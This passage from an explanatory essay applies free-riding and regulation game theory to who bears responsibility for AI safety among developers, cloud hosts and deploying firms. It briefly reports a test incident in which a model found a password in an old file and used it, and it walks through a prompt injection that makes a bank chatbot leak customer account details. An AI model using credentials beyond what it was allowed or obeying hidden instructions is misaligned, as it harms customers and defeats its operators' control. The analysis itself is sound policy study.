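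Now suppose the developer bears 60 of the loss and the customer 40. The developer stops when 60 × e^(−x) equals 10, at x = ln 6, or about 1.8 units. The customer, acting alone, would have stopped at ln 4, or about 1.4 units, so it adds nothing to the developer's effort, and the risk is about 17%. The total of effort and expected losses is 27.9 for the developer and 6.7 for the customer.

| Who bears the loss of 100 | Total effort | Remaining risk |
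|---|---|---|
| One party | ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | 10% |
| Developer 60, customer 40 | ln 6 ≈ 1.8 | 17% |
| Developer 30, customer 20, outsiders 50 | ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 33% |
| Five parties, 20 each | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 | 50% |
| Ten parties, 10 each | 0 | 100% |

The outsiders in the third row are parties, such as the card-payment company, that lose money in a failure but cannot make the system safer.

The risk also depends on which party acts first. If the developer goes first and does nothing, the customer will see this and raise safety to ln 4 by itself. The developer then faces an expected loss of 15, much less than the 27.9 it would pay for doing the work, so it does nothing and the risk rises from 17% to 25%. If the customer went first, it would do nothing, the developer would do the work, and the risk would stay at 17%. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Hal Varian, 2004) therefore recommends that the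 party with less to gain, relative to its costs, act first. AI companies can hardly follow this advice, because a customer can't secure a product before the developer has trained the model.

### The weakest party and the best party

The example assumes that one party's effort can replace another's. This is roughly true of two independent filters in a row. If each lets through one attack in three, the pair lets through one in nine, and it makes no difference which company improves its filter. Varian compares this case with two others. In one, safety depends only on the party that makes the least effort, and in the other, only on the party that makes the most. The table shows all three cases with the 60/40 split.

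| Safety depends on | Risk if the parties minimised their joint costs | Risk if each looks after itself |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10% | 17% |
| The weakest party | 20% | 25% at best, 100% at worst |
| The best party | 10% | 17% or 25% |

The safety of an AI agent often depends on the party with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment. If a bank gives its agent a tool that can send payments without approval, further work by Anthropic on the model may add little protection.

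When safety depends on the weakest party, both parties have to pay for every improvement. A unit of safety therefore costs 20, and the best joint target is ln 5, which leaves a 20% risk. The customer will go no further than ln 4, and the developer gains nothing by going beyond the customer, so the risk is at least 25%. It can be much higher, because neither party has a reason to invest if it expects the other to do nothing. Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, because a newcomer may have higher costs than anyone already there, while systems that depend on total effort become more reliable, because a newcomer may have lower costs.

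Work on a shared component is closer to the best-party case, because a second company that repeated the work less well would add nothing. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools, and later gave it to a foundation. Anthropic argues that an open protocol lets designers build in a security property once, so nobody has to patch it into each deployment separately. Free riding does less damage here because only one party should be doing the work, but that party still has too little reason to do it thoroughly.

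Varian treats the best-party case as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the most to gain doing everything. The figures above also allow another stable outcome. If the customer has already done the job to its own standard of ln 4, the developer could improve on it only by doing the whole job again, at a cost of 17.9, to reduce its expected loss by 5. The developer would leave the weaker version in place, and the risk would stay at 25%.

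Penalties can correct these incentives, but the right kind depends on how the parties' efforts determine safety. Varian shows that charging the developer an extra 40 after any failure would restore the full effort when safety depends on total effort, but that each party must be held to a standard of care when safety depends on the weakest party's effort.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A regulator might try to solve the problem by setting a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make a product less safe if the minimum is low and applies to the wrong party. Their game has two players, a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. It goes as follows:

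1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one player, both or neither.
2. The players agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist leaves safety at that level or raises it, and must at least reach any minimum that applies to it.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety.

Either player may drop out, in which case both earn nothing. If the developer builds to safety level b, the specialist raises it to s, and the developer's share of the revenue is d, their profits are:

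**Developer: d × r × s − c₁ × b²**

**Specialist: (1 − d) × r × s − c₂ × (s − b)²**

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₁ and c₂ set the costs. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs a player more than the last. Both players therefore contribute even without a rule, unlike in the invented example, where one player did everything.

In the table, r, c₁ and c₂ equal 1, as in Laufer and colleagues' examples, and the players split the revenue equally.

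| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer builds to | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the safety level it receives. The developer knows that any safety it leaves out will be missing from the final product and will reduce its revenue, so it builds to 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50.

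If the specialist must meet a minimum safety level of 0.49, it has to reach that level even when it starts from zero, so the developer can stop investing in safety altogether. Doing so saves the developer 0.0625 and reduces its share of the revenue by only 0.005. The specialist does all the work for almost no profit, which is still better for it than dropping out. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

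That drop is tiny, but the same formulas give a larger one when the minimum is 0.38. The developer is still slightly better off doing nothing, and the product is about a quarter less safe than with no rule. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on the rule, so both players ignore it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect for any split of the revenue that gives each player something. A larger example has one developer and three specialists, and includes product performance as well as safety. In that example, a rule that applied only to the specialists lowered safety in two of the three uses.

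The fourth row shows that a strict rule for the specialist alone need not lower safety, which reaches 1.00 here. But the specialist only breaks even, and a real one might well leave the market. With minimums for both players, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they did without a rule. Each was willing to invest more if the other did too, and the rule assures each that the other will. This may help explain why some developers ask for regulation, although a large company can also want rules because they burden its smaller rivals.

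The result depends on assumptions that often fail. In the game, everyone can measure safety, and the specialist can only add to it. In practice, customers can't easily measure a model's safety, and someone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals. The game also assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product. If they can't tell the difference, neither player has much reason to invest without a rule, so there is little safety for a weak rule to reduce. The game leaves out harm to outsiders, cloud providers, outside evaluators, and cheating on the minimum.

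The effect also seems less likely for a model with many different uses. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to banks, hospitals and software firms, and would be unwise to make the model less safe for all of them just because banking rules require banks to compensate. A weak rule that applied to every specialist at once would be more dangerous. The EU's current timetable avoids this by regulating developers first and most high-risk uses later.

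### Engineers who see safety as someone else's job

These calculations assume that people notice the danger and decide that dealing with it isn't worthwhile. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) found a less deliberate response in interviews with 27 people who build AI systems, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with it.

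Their reasons varied with their place in the chain. People who made general tools compared themselves to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. "I didn't make the gun," one said. An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Further along the chain, a technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality products for the defence industry was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users, and thought he should not be part of customer conversations at all.

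The division of work explains part of this. One participant said that nobody had given him any time for responsible AI, so he didn't do it. Another, who studied how customers used the product, saw that engineers who never met customers were filling out the ethics assessments. Growth made the problem worse, since a company that knows its first ten clients personally can't know ten thousand that way.

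But some participants did act. One team had doubts about a client who wanted to track garment workers' movements, so it gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Others said their companies had cancelled contracts over ethical concerns. Participants often saw a distant harm as their responsibility because they feared for their company's reputation, which suggests that free riding is weaker when the public can see whose model or product was involved.

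The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out. The interviews also recorded what engineers said, not how safe their products were. More recent work suggests the same thing but adds little measurement. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure occurred or who can repair it. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions that prevent accountability, including gaps between organisations.

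In the 2026 tests, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left an internet connection open. Stronger financial incentives might not have prevented this if each company believed that the other had closed the connection, but a clear list of tasks might have.

### Lists of who does what

Cloud companies already publish such lists, called shared responsibility models, for ordinary computer security. In Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer that rents basic computing infrastructure manages its own operating systems, applications and data. If it rents a platform, the provider takes over the operating systems. If it buys finished software, the provider also manages most of the rest.

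Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers. The *platform* runs the model, the *application* is the product built on it, and *usage* covers how people work with that product. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include Anthropic, Cisco, Intel and Meta. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its main principle is that exactly one party should be accountable for each activity. In its announcement, CoSAI (2026) says it wants to end a cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

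CoSAI tests its list on a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Suppose the bank runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude through Bedrock. A fraudster sends a complaint with hidden instructions, and the chatbot replies with other customers' account details. The table applies both lists to this case.

| What went wrong | CoSAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed the hidden instructions | Anthropic, as model provider | Platform: AWS or Anthropic |
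| The cloud's isolation did not contain the damage | AWS, as platform provider | Platform: AWS or Anthropic |
| The chatbot could read the whole customer database | The bank, as application developer | Application: the bank |
| Nobody had decided which data the chatbot could use | The bank, as the organisation deploying it | Usage: the bank |

CoSAI's version is more useful to this bank because it separates the company that trained the model from the company that hosts it. Microsoft's version mainly divides tasks between Microsoft and its customers, so that distinction matters less there. In May, CoSAI noted that AWS had not yet published its own AI version.

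But CoSAI does not follow its own principle. For an application built on a hosted platform, it makes the customer and the provider share responsibility for the documents the application retrieves, which can contain hidden instructions. Its summary of the evidence each layer must supply names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. It also makes the application developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability for the behaviour of the most independent agents, for which a single accountable party would be most useful.

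Responsibility is harder to assign for the overnight incident at the card-payment company, in which the model found a password in an old file and used it. Under CoSAI's list, Anthropic is responsible if this was a failure of model safety, and the bank is responsible if it was a failure to limit the agent's tools. Both descriptions are accurate, so the two companies could accept the whole list and still disagree about which item applies.

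Such lists also go out of date. According to a Jotwell review of research on algorithmic supply chains, the parties and data flows in them "perpetually change". A list that a bank drew up in June 2026 would have named the wrong company by winter, because the task of reviewing Fable 5 traffic on Bedrock appears to have passed from Anthropic to AWS between June and November, and some customers then gained the option of handling the alerts themselves.

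CoSAI's framework sets no consequences for a party that neglects its tasks. It leaves those to laws and contracts, and advises companies to write them into their agreements with suppliers. A list of who is responsible for each task can therefore help engineers who sincerely believe a task belongs to someone else, but it does much less to prevent free riding. In the invented example, the customer does nothing because it bears only 40 of the loss, and assigning it a task would not change that amount.

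### One accountable party, or several

The simplest way to stop parties relying on each other is to make one of them accountable for everything. In the invented example, this reduces the risk from 17% to 10%. The accountable party also has a reason to look for dangers that arise between the layers, such as a harmless-looking system prompt that the model misreads. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) takes this approach. It builds on the organisation's AI Controls Matrix, which divides 247 control objectives among five roles, by adding an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". Anthropic voluntarily took a similar position after its own test incidents.

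But no party controls the whole system. The bank can't retrain Fable 5.2, and Anthropic can't see the bank's system prompt. Blycha and colleagues argue that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not make the company responsible for layers it can't control.

The objection is practical as well as moral. Suppose the bank bears the entire loss of 100, but a unit of safety costs it 25 instead of 10 because it has to build extra checks around a model it can't change. It will stop at ln 4 units and leave a 25% risk, which is worse than the 17% under the 60/40 split. In this example, a single accountable party achieves a lower risk than the split only if a unit of safety costs it less than about 16.7.

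In principle, the bank could pay Anthropic to do the work more cheaply. One bank has little influence over standard terms, but a group may have more, as when large American banks helped to design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Even so, a bank has to know which improvements to ask for before it can buy them.

Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a regulated firm such as the bank keeps the primary responsibility, but regulation also recognises the other parties' responsibility according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the bank's own tools, this seems better than either extreme. The bank sees failures first and can switch a tool off within minutes, so it should coordinate the response. Anthropic and AWS should still bear enough of the loss to have a reason to keep their own layers safe.

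The same arrangement would not work for a universal jailbreak, which affects every customer at once and which no customer can fix. The developer is the best choice in that case, as long as it controls the running copies or can get its cloud providers to act.
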